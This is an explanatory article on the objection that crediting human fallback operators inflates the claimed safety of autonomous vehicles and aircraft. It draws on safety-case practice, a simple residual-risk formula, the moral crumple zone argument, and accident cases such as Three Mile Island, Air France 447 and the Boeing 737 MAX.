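# The objection that credit for human fallback inflates the claimed safety of autonomous systems

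## What it means to credit a human fallback

A human fallback is a person who stands ready to help an autonomous machine, or take it over, when the automation cannot handle a situation. The person may work beside the machine or in a control centre in another state. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, writes in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* that every company running driverless vehicles on public roads has some kind of remote operator. He is a leading critic of how the industry describes these operators' work. A developer may cite human fallbacks when arguing that its machine is safe enough to use. Credit is the reduction in risk that the developer claims for a particular safeguard, in this case a person.

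Critics say that crediting a human fallback shifts blame onto operators who had little control over the system. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such operators a moral crumple zone. Critics also say that the credit hides weak automation, because human help makes the machine look safer than it would be alone.

Waymo (2025), Alphabet's robotaxi company, replies that its remote staff supply information while the car's own software always stays in control. Some safety engineers defend bounded credit, meaning that the developer claims credit only for stated hazards and conditions, and only as much as measured human performance supports. Others would cap the credit at a fixed level or allow none.

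### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The developer makes a broad claim, such as "this robotaxi service is safe enough for these streets", and supports it with narrower claims, which are supported in turn by test results, analyses and operating data. The British standards body's definition, in *safety case* (BSI, 2023), ties the argument to a specific application and operating environment. An argument that a robotaxi is safe in Phoenix therefore does not show that the same car is safe on an icy mountain road.

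An "acceptably safe" system still carries some risk. *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, a 2023 Waymo paper by Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, takes its terms from the automotive standard ISO 26262. Risk there combines the probability of harm with its severity, and residual risk is what remains after the developer has put its safety measures in place. A person who can intervene when the machine gets into trouble is one such measure, which is why human fallback is part of the safety argument.

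Waymo's safety case openly includes the people who support its vehicles. Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues apply the case to the whole driverless ride-hailing service, including dispatchers, rider support, roadside crews and remote assistants, and not just to the driving software. They argue that the company fields an entire fleet and can assess it thoroughly only at that level. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, a later Waymo paper by Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), lists twelve criteria for approving a new release and places remote assistance in an "in-service operational layer" alongside maintenance and depot work. The paper leaves out numerical targets, so readers cannot learn from it how much of the service's safety Waymo attributes to people.

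Safety cases have also moved from company practice into regulation. On 24 June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, which centres on a safety-case approach, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk and performs at least as well as a competent human driver, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. The proposal for a companion global regulation, UNECE's *ADS* (2026), calls for a safety case showing that the automation can perform the entire driving task. The rules contain little about the people behind the automation. The draft UN regulation referred to remote functions 19 times but defined only one, remote termination, according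 to GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*.

### Driving, assisting and stopping

In remote driving, a distant person controls the machine's motion directly and in real time. In remote assistance, the person gives information or advice while the automation keeps control of motion. Both definitions follow SAE J3016, the car industry's standard vocabulary, which adds that remote assistance is given when the automation meets a situation it cannot manage, so that the trip can continue.

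In *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) propose distinguishing remote assistance from remote driving by where the human input enters the vehicle's system. Driving software senses the surroundings, plans a path, and acts through steering, throttle and brakes. The person is assisting if the input enters at the sensing or planning stage, and driving if it goes straight to the controllers or actuators. A steering wheel on the operator's desk is therefore an unreliable sign of remote driving. An operator could turn the wheel to show that the car should go around an object, and this would still be assistance if the software treated the movement only as a hint about the object.

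The NTSB, the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes an everyday example in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi with nobody aboard stopped in Austin, Texas, for a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car's software sent a query to remote assistance, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove on past the bus without a crash. These findings are preliminary, and the NTSB had not yet determined a probable cause. The agent did not steer the car, so this was remote assistance on Shi and colleagues' test, but the wrong answer was still enough to send the car past the bus.

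The same division of labour can arise indoors. Suppose a warehouse robot's cameras pick up a dark shape on the floor, and its software cannot tell whether the shape is torn plastic wrap or the leg of a crouching worker. The robot stops and sends a picture to a supervisor in another building. If the supervisor taps "plastic" and the robot plans its own way over it, that is remote assistance. If the supervisor steers the robot past with a joystick, that is remote driving. A colleague on the floor who walks over and picks up the plastic is an on-site fallback. Koopman, in *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, counts six such roles (operator, supervisor, decision-maker, responder, standby and maintainer), each with an on-site and a remote version, and expects nearly every physical AI system to need most of them.

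The robot's halt in the aisle is a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that a machine enters to reduce risk when it cannot continue. Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems*, note that more highly automated vehicles (SAE Levels 4 and 5) must be able to reach this state on their own. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, stress that a minimal risk condition is only the least risky state available at the time, and not necessarily a safe one. For example, a car stopped on a motorway shoulder still has traffic passing it at speed.

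Stopping also tends to create a need for human help. Kröger and Brettin collected nearly 30 reasons for such a stop, including sensor faults, lost radio links, flash ice and misbehaving passengers. Under EU rules, a fully automated vehicle may leave the stopped state only after its own checks, an operator, or both have confirmed that the cause is gone. A 2024 ISO standard requires human interaction every time. In many of the incidents that *When Stopping Fails* (2026) examines, police officers or firefighters at the scene had to reach remote assistance or disable the self-driving system by hand.

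### A formula for residual risk

A person can remove hazards that would have defeated the automation, and can also create hazards by giving a wrong answer. A simple model keeps the two effects apart:

Residual risk = λ(1 − c·s) + q·e

- λ is the rate of hazards that the automation cannot resolve alone, for instance per million miles.
- c is the share of those hazards in which a person comes in.
- s is the person's success rate once involved.
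- q is the rate at which the machine requests help, for any reason.
- e is the share of answers that cause a hazard.

The product c·s is the share of hazards that a person both reaches and resolves, so λ(1 − c·s) is the rate of hazards that remain. The product q·e is the rate of new hazards from bad answers. Only hazards caused by the answer should count toward e, because a failure to resolve an existing hazard already lowers s and would otherwise be counted twice.

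Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robotaxi meets 10 hazards per million miles that it cannot resolve alone. A person intervenes in 90 per cent of them (c = 0.9) and succeeds 95 per cent of the time (s = 0.95), which leaves 10 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.95) = 1.45 unresolved hazards per million miles. The car also asks for help 1,000 times per million miles, and one answer in 2,000 causes a hazard (e = 0.0005), so bad answers add 0.5 hazards per million miles. If the person intervenes in only 60 per cent of the hazards, the unresolved hazards rise from 1.45 to 4.3 per million miles.

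| Invented case | Unresolved hazards | Hazards from bad answers | Total per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human fallback | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| c = 0.9, s = 0.95 | 1.45 | 0.5 | 1.95 |
| c = 0.6, s = 0.95 | 4.3 | 0.5 | 4.8 |

In the middle row, people remove 8.55 hazards per million miles and add 0.5, a large net benefit. That benefit depends on e, the share of answers that are harmful, staying very small. The car asks for help far more often than it encounters a hazard it cannot resolve, so the whole benefit would disappear if about 0.86 per cent of answers were harmful.

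Each quantity corresponds to something that can go wrong on the road. λ includes stops that leave a vehicle somewhere dangerous, as well as situations it fails to handle while moving. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that the kind of situation described by "cannot manage" in the SAE definition of remote assistance could lead to unreasonable risk.

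The share c depends first on whether the machine detects that it needs help and then waits for it. In 2023 a Cruise robotaxi struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and sent an alert to its remote centre. As Koopman recounts, it then began to pull over without waiting for a reply, dragging the pedestrian, who was trapped underneath. Remote staff had no chance to intervene, so their skill made no difference. A dropped radio link lowers c in the same way.

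The evidence on s so far is mostly about why the operator's job is hard. Kröger and Brettin describe an operator who may be looking after several vehicles, must understand an unfamiliar scene from incomplete data, and goes abruptly from having little to do to having a great deal. They judge errors "rather likely", though they expect fewer as operators gain experience. A developer who uses s = 0.95 in a safety case would need measurements from this kind of work to support it.

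The Austin school bus is one instance of q·e. Another occurred in January 2024, when, according to Koopman, a Waymo car entered a junction on a red light after an incorrect command from a remote operator. A moped rider who had the green light fell and slid, but there were no reports of injuries. The automation keeps control of motion during remote assistance, but it can't always catch such mistakes. Shi and colleagues explain that when an assistant tells the software that an area is drivable, the software may disregard an object it had already detected there, which makes its own collision avoidance unreliable.

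The model is cruder than a real risk assessment. It counts hazards, so it approximates risk only if all hazards are about equally severe. It also treats the five quantities as independent, although a surge in requests could easily leave operators less time for each one and lower s. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues say that a fully quantitative sum of risks from such different sources is not currently achievable, and Waymo combines its twelve criteria by judgement. The formula is useful mainly for identifying which quantity a claim about human fallback depends on.

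### Three ways of counting a person

The most open way to credit a person is to include them as a factor in the risk estimate. The developer states values for c and s and claims the resulting reduction in unresolved hazards as credit, which in the invented example is 8.55 per million miles before subtracting the bad answers. Anyone who doubts the figure knows to check those two values. If the safety case is based on a person coming in 90 per cent of the time and the logged rate is 60 per cent, the true rate of unresolved hazards is about three times the claimed one.

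A developer can also require less of a component because a person is there to step in. Safety standards assign components an integrity level, which sets how rigorously engineers must develop and test them, and the presence of a person may justify a lower level. In the formula, this means accepting a larger λ. To get unresolved hazards down to 1.45 per million miles without human help, the automation would need a λ of 1.45. With the hypothetical operators behind it, a λ of 10 is enough, which is almost seven times as high.

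The argument can also include human help implicitly, through the operating record. One of Waymo's twelve criteria compares the predicted collision rate of a new release with a human benchmark, and the prediction draws partly on collisions and near-collisions from past operations, when remote assistants were part of the service. Their work can affect the result even if nobody writes down a value for c or s. In the invented example, the record would show 1.95 hazards per million miles, the same as for a machine with a λ of 1.95 and no helpers, so an outsider could not tell from the total alone which of the two machines is on the road.

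The difference would appear on a day when the calls went unanswered, because one machine would stay at 1.95 and the other would go to 10. In October 2026 the United Kingdom submitted a paper on remote support to the UN working group on automated driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, its suggestions include possible new requirements for how a vehicle must perform when the remote support it expects does not arrive.

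## The objection that operators take the blame

When a developer relies on a person to catch a hazard and the person misses it, someone has to take responsibility for the harm. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the blame tends to fall on whoever was nearest to the machine, even if that person had little control over it. The name comes from the part of a car body that crumples to absorb the force of a crash.

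Automation spreads control over a machine among many people, including software engineers, display designers and the managers who set procedures. The public still looks for one person to hold responsible, and the operator is the easiest to find. Elish notes that when people speak of "human error", they usually mean the operator's error and not the designer's. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation by making the operator look like the faulty part.

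Elish writes that operators can end up taking the blame by accident or by intent, and she means something more structural than a company picking a scapegoat. She is writing about how people perceive blame, mainly in the United States, and she leaves theories of legal liability aside. She does not oppose automation, which she credits with making air travel much safer.

### Autopilots in court

The argument grew out of a study of aviation. *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (Elish and Hwang, 2015) traced how American courts and regulators dealt with the autopilot. A 1916 newspaper headline announced a device that made airships "foolproof", and in 1947 a US military plane crossed the Atlantic under automatic control while most of the crew played cards and read. Elish and Hwang found that liability mostly stayed with pilots and airlines rather than shifting to the machines' designers, even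 though machines were doing so much of the flying.

Elish and Hwang call the operator a "liability sponge", who takes on liability for actions that many people shared in. A federal rule makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft, and courts have consistently upheld it. In *Klein v. United States* (1975), a small plane crashed in the turbulence behind a large jet, and the court blamed the pilot for not switching on an autopilot that would have corrected for the turbulence. In *Goldsmith v. Martin Marietta* (1962), the plaintiff argued that a crew had accidentally turned off the autopilot because its switch had no guard. The claim against the manufacturer, Bendix, failed because the equipment manual warned of that danger.

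Courts have not always blamed the human operator. In *Nelson v. American Airlines* (1968), a passenger sued the airline, not the pilot, after an autopilot malfunction threw the plane into a violent manoeuvre. A California appeals court required the airline to prove that the cause was unknown and unpreventable. In *Federal Insurance v. Piper Aircraft*, an appeals court upheld a verdict against the manufacturer. Elish and Hwang themselves expect a plaintiff with physical evidence of a defect to win, but crashes usually destroy such evidence. Part of the tendency to blame operators therefore comes from the difficulty of proving a malfunction, not from a belief that machines don't fail.

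### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania were clearing a clogged pipe when they accidentally cut off water that carried heat away from the reactor. The automation shut the reactor down and started backup pumps, as its designers intended. But somebody had left valves on the backup supply closed after a test two days earlier. A relief valve had also opened to release pressure and then failed to close, so cooling water was draining away.

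No instrument showed the operators directly how much cooling water was left. They had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. With alarms going off, they concluded that there was too much water and shut off the remaining backup pumps. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of its uranium core melted. Elish writes that the operators lacked the information and the authority to correct the fault. But they could override the pumps, which was dangerous without the missing information.

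Two weeks later, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times attributed the accident primarily to human error. The presidential commission that investigated it wrote that the equipment was good enough that, "except for human failures", the accident would have been a minor incident. In Elish's view, the operators took the blame for a badly designed control room and for managers who had kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with the clogged pipe.

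The official inquiries looked beyond the operators. The opening findings of the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* list human, institutional and mechanical failures together, and say that equipment faults and poor training helped keep staff from recognising the plant's condition. A separate study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission examined how far control-room design, training and emergency procedures had caused the operators' errors. Elish acknowledges that expert accounts complicated the story but argues that the simpler version lasted in public memory. Her evidence is a few headlines and a 1999 television documentary, which illustrate the pattern but don't show how common it was.

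### Air France Flight 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. In normal operation the A330's computers override any command that would cause a stall. That night ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected and the flight computers switched to a mode without stall protection, as designed.

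The French accident investigation agency, the BEA, reconstructed what followed in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). The captain was resting, and the copilot at the controls pulled the nose up. Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the other copilot called out that they had lost the speed readings, and soon afterwards he asked him several times to descend. A continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the disconnection and sounded for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. The aircraft stalled and hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

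The pilots had poor information. They had no clear message that the airspeed readings disagreed and no display of the angle at which the wings met the air. Guidance bars on their screens may have made pulling up seem correct. The computers also discarded the angle reading whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so the stall warning stopped when the stall was at its worst and came back when the pilot lowered the nose. Neither copilot had practised manual flying or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude. In Slate's *Letting Autopilot Off the Hook* (2016), Elish argues that automation was partly to blame for their mistakes, because pilots who mostly supervise an autopilot rarely fly by hand in such conditions.

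Elish points out that American coverage of the BEA report led with the pilots' mistakes. A CNN story did not mention until its second half that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the tubes. Other coverage blamed the crew less. In *Final verdict on Air France 447*, Popham (2012) wrote in the Independent that pilot error was not the sole cause, under a headline about sensors that "left pilots helpless".

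Airbus and Air France blamed pilot error, and in April 2023 a French court acquitted them both. The court found some "imprudence" but no indisputable causal link to the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). On 21 May 2026 the Paris appeals court convicted both companies of corporate manslaughter and held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to Al Jazeera's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026). The head of the victims' association said that the dead pilots had been "rehabilitated", Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) reported. Both companies said they would appeal. The verdict is consistent with Elish's account, because she expects moral crumple zones to form in the immediate aftermath of a publicised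 accident. It also shows that blame can later shift from pilots to companies, though in this case that took almost 17 years.

Operators do not always take the blame, and Koopman argues the opposite, that an AI system can shield the people behind it. Elish herself offers a counterexample, the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the mid-1980s. The press blamed the computer, not the technicians. By then, nearly two years had passed since the first overdose, and inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. The technicians also had no way to see that anything was wrong, and the machine had clearly failed to work as designed.

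On this account, an operator is most likely to be blamed when the accident is sudden and public, the operator had some sign of trouble, and the machine worked as its designers intended. The remote assistant's mistake in the Austin school bus incident nearly fits this description.

### From credit to blame

Elish does not discuss safety cases, but her argument extends to them in four steps:

1. The developer names a person in the safety case as the safeguard against a hazard.
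2. The person gets too little time, information or authority to deal with the hazard reliably.
3. The hazard occurs, and the person does not prevent the harm.
4. The record shows that the person failed at an assigned task, and blame follows.

Elish argues that operators work under poor conditions and are blamed when the system fails. The objection extends this argument with the claim that the developer made it easier to blame operators by counting them as a safeguard when it claimed the system was safe.

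She comes closest to it when she discusses how regulators certify autopilots. By her account, an autopilot meets the standard if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the autopilot has still worked correctly, so the pilot is the only part of the system that could have malfunctioned. The American guidance she cites allows a pilot three seconds to begin correcting a recognised fault in cruise, and one second during manoeuvres and approach. Elish and Hwang knew of no studies supporting either figure. But the guidance covers small aircraft, so it does not show what regulators assumed about the crew of an A330.

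BEA provides better evidence on that point. Under the safety model in use at the time, a total loss of airspeed readings counted as a "major" failure, which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". That rating assumed that pilots would keep the aircraft under control, diagnose the problem quickly and find the right procedure. BEA concluded that the accident did not bear out those assumptions. In effect, the sensor failure was considered tolerable because the crew was expected to cope, much as a developer might accept a lower integrity level for a component because a person is there to step in if it fails.

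The same thing could happen with a robotaxi. Suppose cars sometimes stop on level crossings, and a safety case credits remote assistants with moving 95 per cent of them before a train arrives. An assistant looking after ten cars gets a still image and twenty seconds to reply. The assistant replies late, and a train hits the car. The log shows that the software met its specification, because it stopped, detected that it needed help and requested it on time, so the only failure recorded is the assistant's.

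### Operators who really are at fault

Some operators have real control and misuse it. Flight 447 is an awkward case for Elish because she agrees that the pilots should have had the knowledge and time to recover. The engines and flight controls worked throughout. BEA judged that the second copilot's calls to descend, though imprecise, were enough to manage the situation in the short term. In other accidents, the operator may not have been watching, as police alleged of the safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 crash.

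One way to separate the two kinds of failure is to ask how other trained people would have done in the same position. The fault lies with the individual if nearly all of them would have coped, and with the job if many would have failed. For Flight 447, BEA's findings point more towards the job, because it concluded that the design of the stall warning, combined with the way airlines train pilots, does not reliably produce the response that designers expect. In MIT Technology Review's *When algorithms mess up, the nearest human gets the blame* (2019), Elish argued that regulators should consider in advance whether the role they ask of a safety driver is reasonable.

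Her argument therefore can't excuse every operator, but it holds wherever most competent people would fail in the role. The risk estimate also has to include negligence. If one assistant in fifty is looking at a phone when a call comes in, the developer has to account for that in s, the success rate, even if those assistants deserve a reprimand.

### Liability as a separate matter

Credit for human fallback is a forecast of how operators will perform, which is a separate matter from deciding who must pay or face punishment after harm occurs. A developer could take credit for its operators in the safety case and still accept full liability for their mistakes. Accident investigators keep a similar separation. The BEA states that its investigations are not meant to apportion blame, and under EU law a safety recommendation must never create a presumption of liability. The French courts reached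 opposite verdicts on Flight 447, and neither changed how likely pilots are to recover from a loss of airspeed readings.

This defeats any claim that credit automatically makes an operator liable, but Elish does not make that claim. Credit could still affect who is blamed in practice, because a written assignment of a task can become evidence. In *Goldsmith*, the Bendix manual in effect left it to the crew to avoid the unguarded switch, and the court treated the manual's warning as a kind of guard. A company could try to use a safety case in the same way, in court or at a disciplinary hearing. The parallel is loose, since a manual is addressed to the crew, while a remote assistant may never see the safety case. A single ruling from 1962 is also little guide to what a court would decide about a robotaxi.

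A safety case that relies on human fallback could also hurt the company. Prosecutors in the Flight 447 appeal focused partly on poor training. Air France's lawyer said the airline had the means to provide high-altitude training but had sincerely believed it unnecessary, according to Al Jazeera. The airline's assumption about what its crews could manage became part of the case against it. If a robotaxi developer's safety case relied on an assistant with twenty seconds and a still image, that assumption might be used against the developer too.

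### Unfair blame and accurate estimates

A company can treat its operators unfairly and still estimate its risk correctly. In the earlier invented example, people intervene in 9 hazards per million miles and succeed 95 per cent of the time, so they would fail about 45 times over 100 million miles. If the company unfairly dismissed somebody after each failure, its estimate would still be correct. An estimate can also be far too optimistic when nobody is blamed. Examples of scapegoating therefore aren't enough to show that a claimed credit is too high. Critics need evidence about how often people intervene and succeed.

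Unfair blame is still a reason to look for that evidence, because the lack of time or information that makes it unfair to blame an operator also makes the operator more likely to fail. If a company keeps disciplining operators for missing the same kind of hazard, the success rate its safety case gives them is worth checking.

Blame can also delay the discovery that an estimate is wrong. Suppose the assistants at the level crossing succeed only half the time. The safety case predicts one failure in 20 calls, but about ten occur. Each failure, taken alone, could be the one the developer expected. If the company treats each as a personal lapse, retrains the assistant and closes the file, people may not notice that there were ten failures instead of one.

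BEA's investigation of the Flight 447 crash found a comparable gap. Crews had repeatedly failed to apply the procedure for lost airspeed before the crash, but the feedback systems of the organisations involved had neither identified nor corrected the problem. BEA did not attribute this to a habit of blaming individual pilots, so the accident supports only part of the argument. It shows that nobody had used the earlier evidence that crews did not perform as the safety model assumed to revise that model.

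## The objection that human help hides weak automation

Masking occurs when human help makes a machine look safer than it would be alone. It can happen without an accident and without anyone blaming an operator. Skilled operators mask the most, because a hazard they resolve in time never appears in a crash record.

Suppose there are two robotaxi services. System A meets 2 hazards per million miles that its automation cannot resolve, and it has no human help, so 2 remain. System B meets 10 such hazards, but its remote staff resolve 80 per cent of them, which also leaves 2. If the staff resolved a smaller share, System B's total would rise above 2.

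| Unresolved hazards per million miles | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Staff resolve 80 per cent | 2 | 2 |
| Overloaded staff resolve 40 per cent | 2 | 6 |
| Radio link lost | 2 | 10 |

If B loses its link for 1 per cent of its miles, its long-run average risk rises only from 2 to 2.08, which nobody would notice in crash statistics. But the bad miles tend to come together. If they were scattered at random, a defender of B could reasonably answer that 2.08 is its true risk, almost as low as A's. In *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*, Kane, Black and Koopman (2019) list mistakes they have seen in safety cases for autonomous systems, including the assumption that unusual events strike each vehicle independently. They point out that extreme weather, for example, can affect many vehicles in the same area at once.

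Staff can also run out of capacity when many vehicles need help at once. In normal conditions, B's staff resolve 8 of the 10 hazards it meets per million miles. Suppose a snowstorm doubles the hazards for both systems. A now has 4 unresolved hazards per million miles. B meets 20, and if its staff still resolve 80 per cent, it also has 4 unresolved. If they can resolve no more than 8, 12 remain, three times as many as for A.

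B may still be fit for use if it has plenty of staff and several independent radio links. But a developer who quotes B's 2 hazards per million miles as a measure of its software makes the software look five times better than it is.

### What operating records leave out

Kane and colleagues describe one source of masking, the "human filter" pitfall, in which data collected while people are present under-represents the failures those people prevented. *The Human Filter Pitfall for autonomous system safety*, an excerpt from their paper, gives the example of automatic emergency braking, which backs up a human driver. Suppose the braking system has trouble with obstacles in tight curves. Drivers habitually slow down for them, so the system rarely has to act there, and years of data contain almost no sign of the weakness.

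A developer then puts the same braking system in a driverless car. The car takes the curve as fast as its tyres allow, whereas a cautious driver would go slowly enough to stop within the visible distance. The car therefore depends on emergency braking where that braking is weakest, yet the developer's long, accurate record suggests that nothing is wrong.

Crash statistics for human drivers have a similar gap, because they show only where people drive badly. A driverless car could pass thorough tests in those situations and still fail at something that people do safely every day.

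The braking example is hypothetical, and it fits remote assistance only in part. A driver who slows down for a bend leaves no record that the braking system needed the help. A robotaxi can log its requests for help, so its developer can later study what the person contributed. Unrequested help is much harder to identify afterwards. A warehouse worker who habitually picks loose plastic wrap out of a robot's path may be removing an obstacle the robot can't handle, and its developer may never find out.

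Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that supervising a road test gets harder as the automation matures, which can cancel out some of the progress. They treat the automation and its human supervisor as a combined system, whose failures include those that the supervisor does not successfully handle. In an invented example, if the automation fails 10 times per million miles and the supervisor handles 80 per cent of the failures, 2 get through. If engineers cut the failures to 4 but the supervisor, who now has little to do, handles only 40 per cent, 2.4 get through.

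That argument applies best to people who must notice a failure themselves. Noticing is easier for a remote assistant whom the car alerts, provided the car detects when it needs help.

### How an assumed driver lowers the requirements

ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard, shows how far an assumed driver can lower a component's integrity level. It grades a possible malfunction on three scales:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries that people may not survive).
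- Exposure runs from E1 (very low probability) to E4 (high probability).
- Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

The three grades together determine the integrity level, which runs from A, the least demanding, to D, the most demanding. Malfunctions with low enough grades get no level and need only ordinary quality management.

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the table that engineers use to assign levels to malfunctions. At the highest severity and exposure, a malfunction gets level D if a driver would find it difficult or impossible to control, level C if a driver could normally control it, and level B if a driver could control it simply. The same malfunction in the same part can therefore get any of these three levels,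 depending on what engineers assume about the driver.

In the table, arguing that drivers would normally cope can lower a developer's level from D to C. Showing that exposure is one grade lower, or that the injuries are one grade less severe, would give the same reduction. The rule makes sense for a car with a driver, since drivers do correct many faults.

Sometimes counting on the driver removes the integrity requirement altogether. Abbaspour and colleagues, engineers at Qualcomm, analysed a feature that steers the car on suitable roads while the driver's hands are off the wheel. They judged that if it switched on by mistake on an unsuitable road, it could cause severe or life-threatening injuries, but that drivers could normally control the situation. They gave the hazard no integrity level because the driver remains responsible for the car. They use the example to argue that parts without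 an integrity level still need a safety analysis, because the AI in them can cause harm by misjudging a scene even when nothing has broken.

### An assumption that outlives the driver

The assumption that a driver will handle failures can remain in a car's design after the driver is removed. Kane and colleagues call this the "implicit controllability" pitfall. *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety*, another excerpt from their paper, considers a company that adds a self-driving kit to a conventional car. The carmaker chose integrity levels for the car's parts on the assumption that a competent person would be at the wheel. The excerpt's examples of what the driver would do include pressing the brake pedal harder if power assistance fails, keeping the car under control if a tyre bursts, and steering to a stop by starlight if the lights fail at speed.

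The kit must be able to do all of this, or the carmaker's safety argument no longer holds. Its designers may not know everything the carmaker assumed, because they may not have access to the original analysis. Kane and colleagues advise them to analyse the vehicle's possible malfunctions afresh and to assume that any defect reported in comparable production cars could also occur in theirs.

Remote staff can't fill most of these gaps, because a person answering questions from another city cannot press a brake pedal or correct a skid. A developer could therefore claim no credit for its remote assistants and still rely on human help, through a years-old assumption about a driver who is no longer there. *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes* (Monkhouse, 2022) argues more broadly that engineers need to re-examine controllability when people and automation share control.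 These are warnings about what a safety case can miss, not evidence that any particular robotaxi has the flaw.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX showed what can happen when a design relies on a wrong assumption about how people will respond. The aircraft had larger engines than its predecessor, and Boeing found in tests that they tended to push the nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle. Boeing responded with aerodynamic changes and an automatic function called MCAS, which moved the stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

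The original MCAS worked when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted, and a high reading from either of two angle sensors could trigger it. Pilots could stop or reverse the stabilizer movement with switches on the control wheel. If they used the switches and the angle reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

Boeing had to assess what would happen if MCAS activated when it should not. It rated this hazard "major", the same word that the A330's safety model used for a total loss of airspeed readings. For Boeing, the rating meant that the hazard would have a remote probability and could reduce the crew's control or increase their workload. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a report from September 2019, sets out what Boeing assumed about pilots:

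- They would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a specific procedure.
- They would not need exceptional skill or strength.
- They would act immediately to relieve any extra force on the controls.
- They would follow the procedures they had memorised in training.

Boeing used the same assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. It also had pilots assess the hazard in a simulator, but its engineers moved the simulated stabiliser directly, without simulating a cause, such as a faulty angle sensor. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and felt the nose drop, but they did not have to deal with the other alerts that a faulty sensor would set off. After deciding in March 2016 to revise MCAS, Boeing had pilots evaluate it in a simulator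 again and kept the rating.

Because of this rating, Boeing had to show that each system supporting MCAS met the safety requirements for a "major" hazard. NTSB does not identify which parts of the design a more severe rating would have changed, but it explains that these ratings determine the requirements for equipment, crew procedures and training. Optimistic assumptions about pilots can therefore weaken all three.

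On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with its left angle sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew countered it, and MCAS acted again. Later in the flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew did not fully counter the last few movements. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

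Another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault on its previous flight. After several nose-down movements, the captain used the cut-out switches, which disconnect the stabiliser's motor. He switched the motor back on, but the problem returned, so he disconnected it again. The crew adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight. After landing, the captain told an engineer about the disagreeing speed and altitude readings and a warning light. A record that counts only accidents would list that flight as a success, although the crew had saved the aircraft from a fault that contributed to 189 deaths on its next flight.

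On 7 November 2018, the FAA issued an emergency directive that described the symptoms of a faulty sensor and told pilots to disconnect the stabiliser motor and leave it off. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa, and its left angle sensor soon read about 59 degrees higher than the right. The captain only partly countered the first MCAS movement. The crew discussed the cut-out switches, which disconnect the motor, and the flight data suggest that they used them. But the stabiliser was still pushing the nose down, so they had to keep pulling on the controls. The motor appears to have been on again about half a minute before impact. MCAS acted once more, and all 157 people aboard died. FAA's *737 RTS Summary* (2022) lists an emergency order of prohibition among the agency's responses to the crash.

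The NTSB found that the pilots on all three flights responded differently from one another, and none of the responses matched Boeing's assumptions. The report was about the gap between those assumptions and what crews faced, with several alarms going off at once. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt noted that it did not analyse the pilots' actions.

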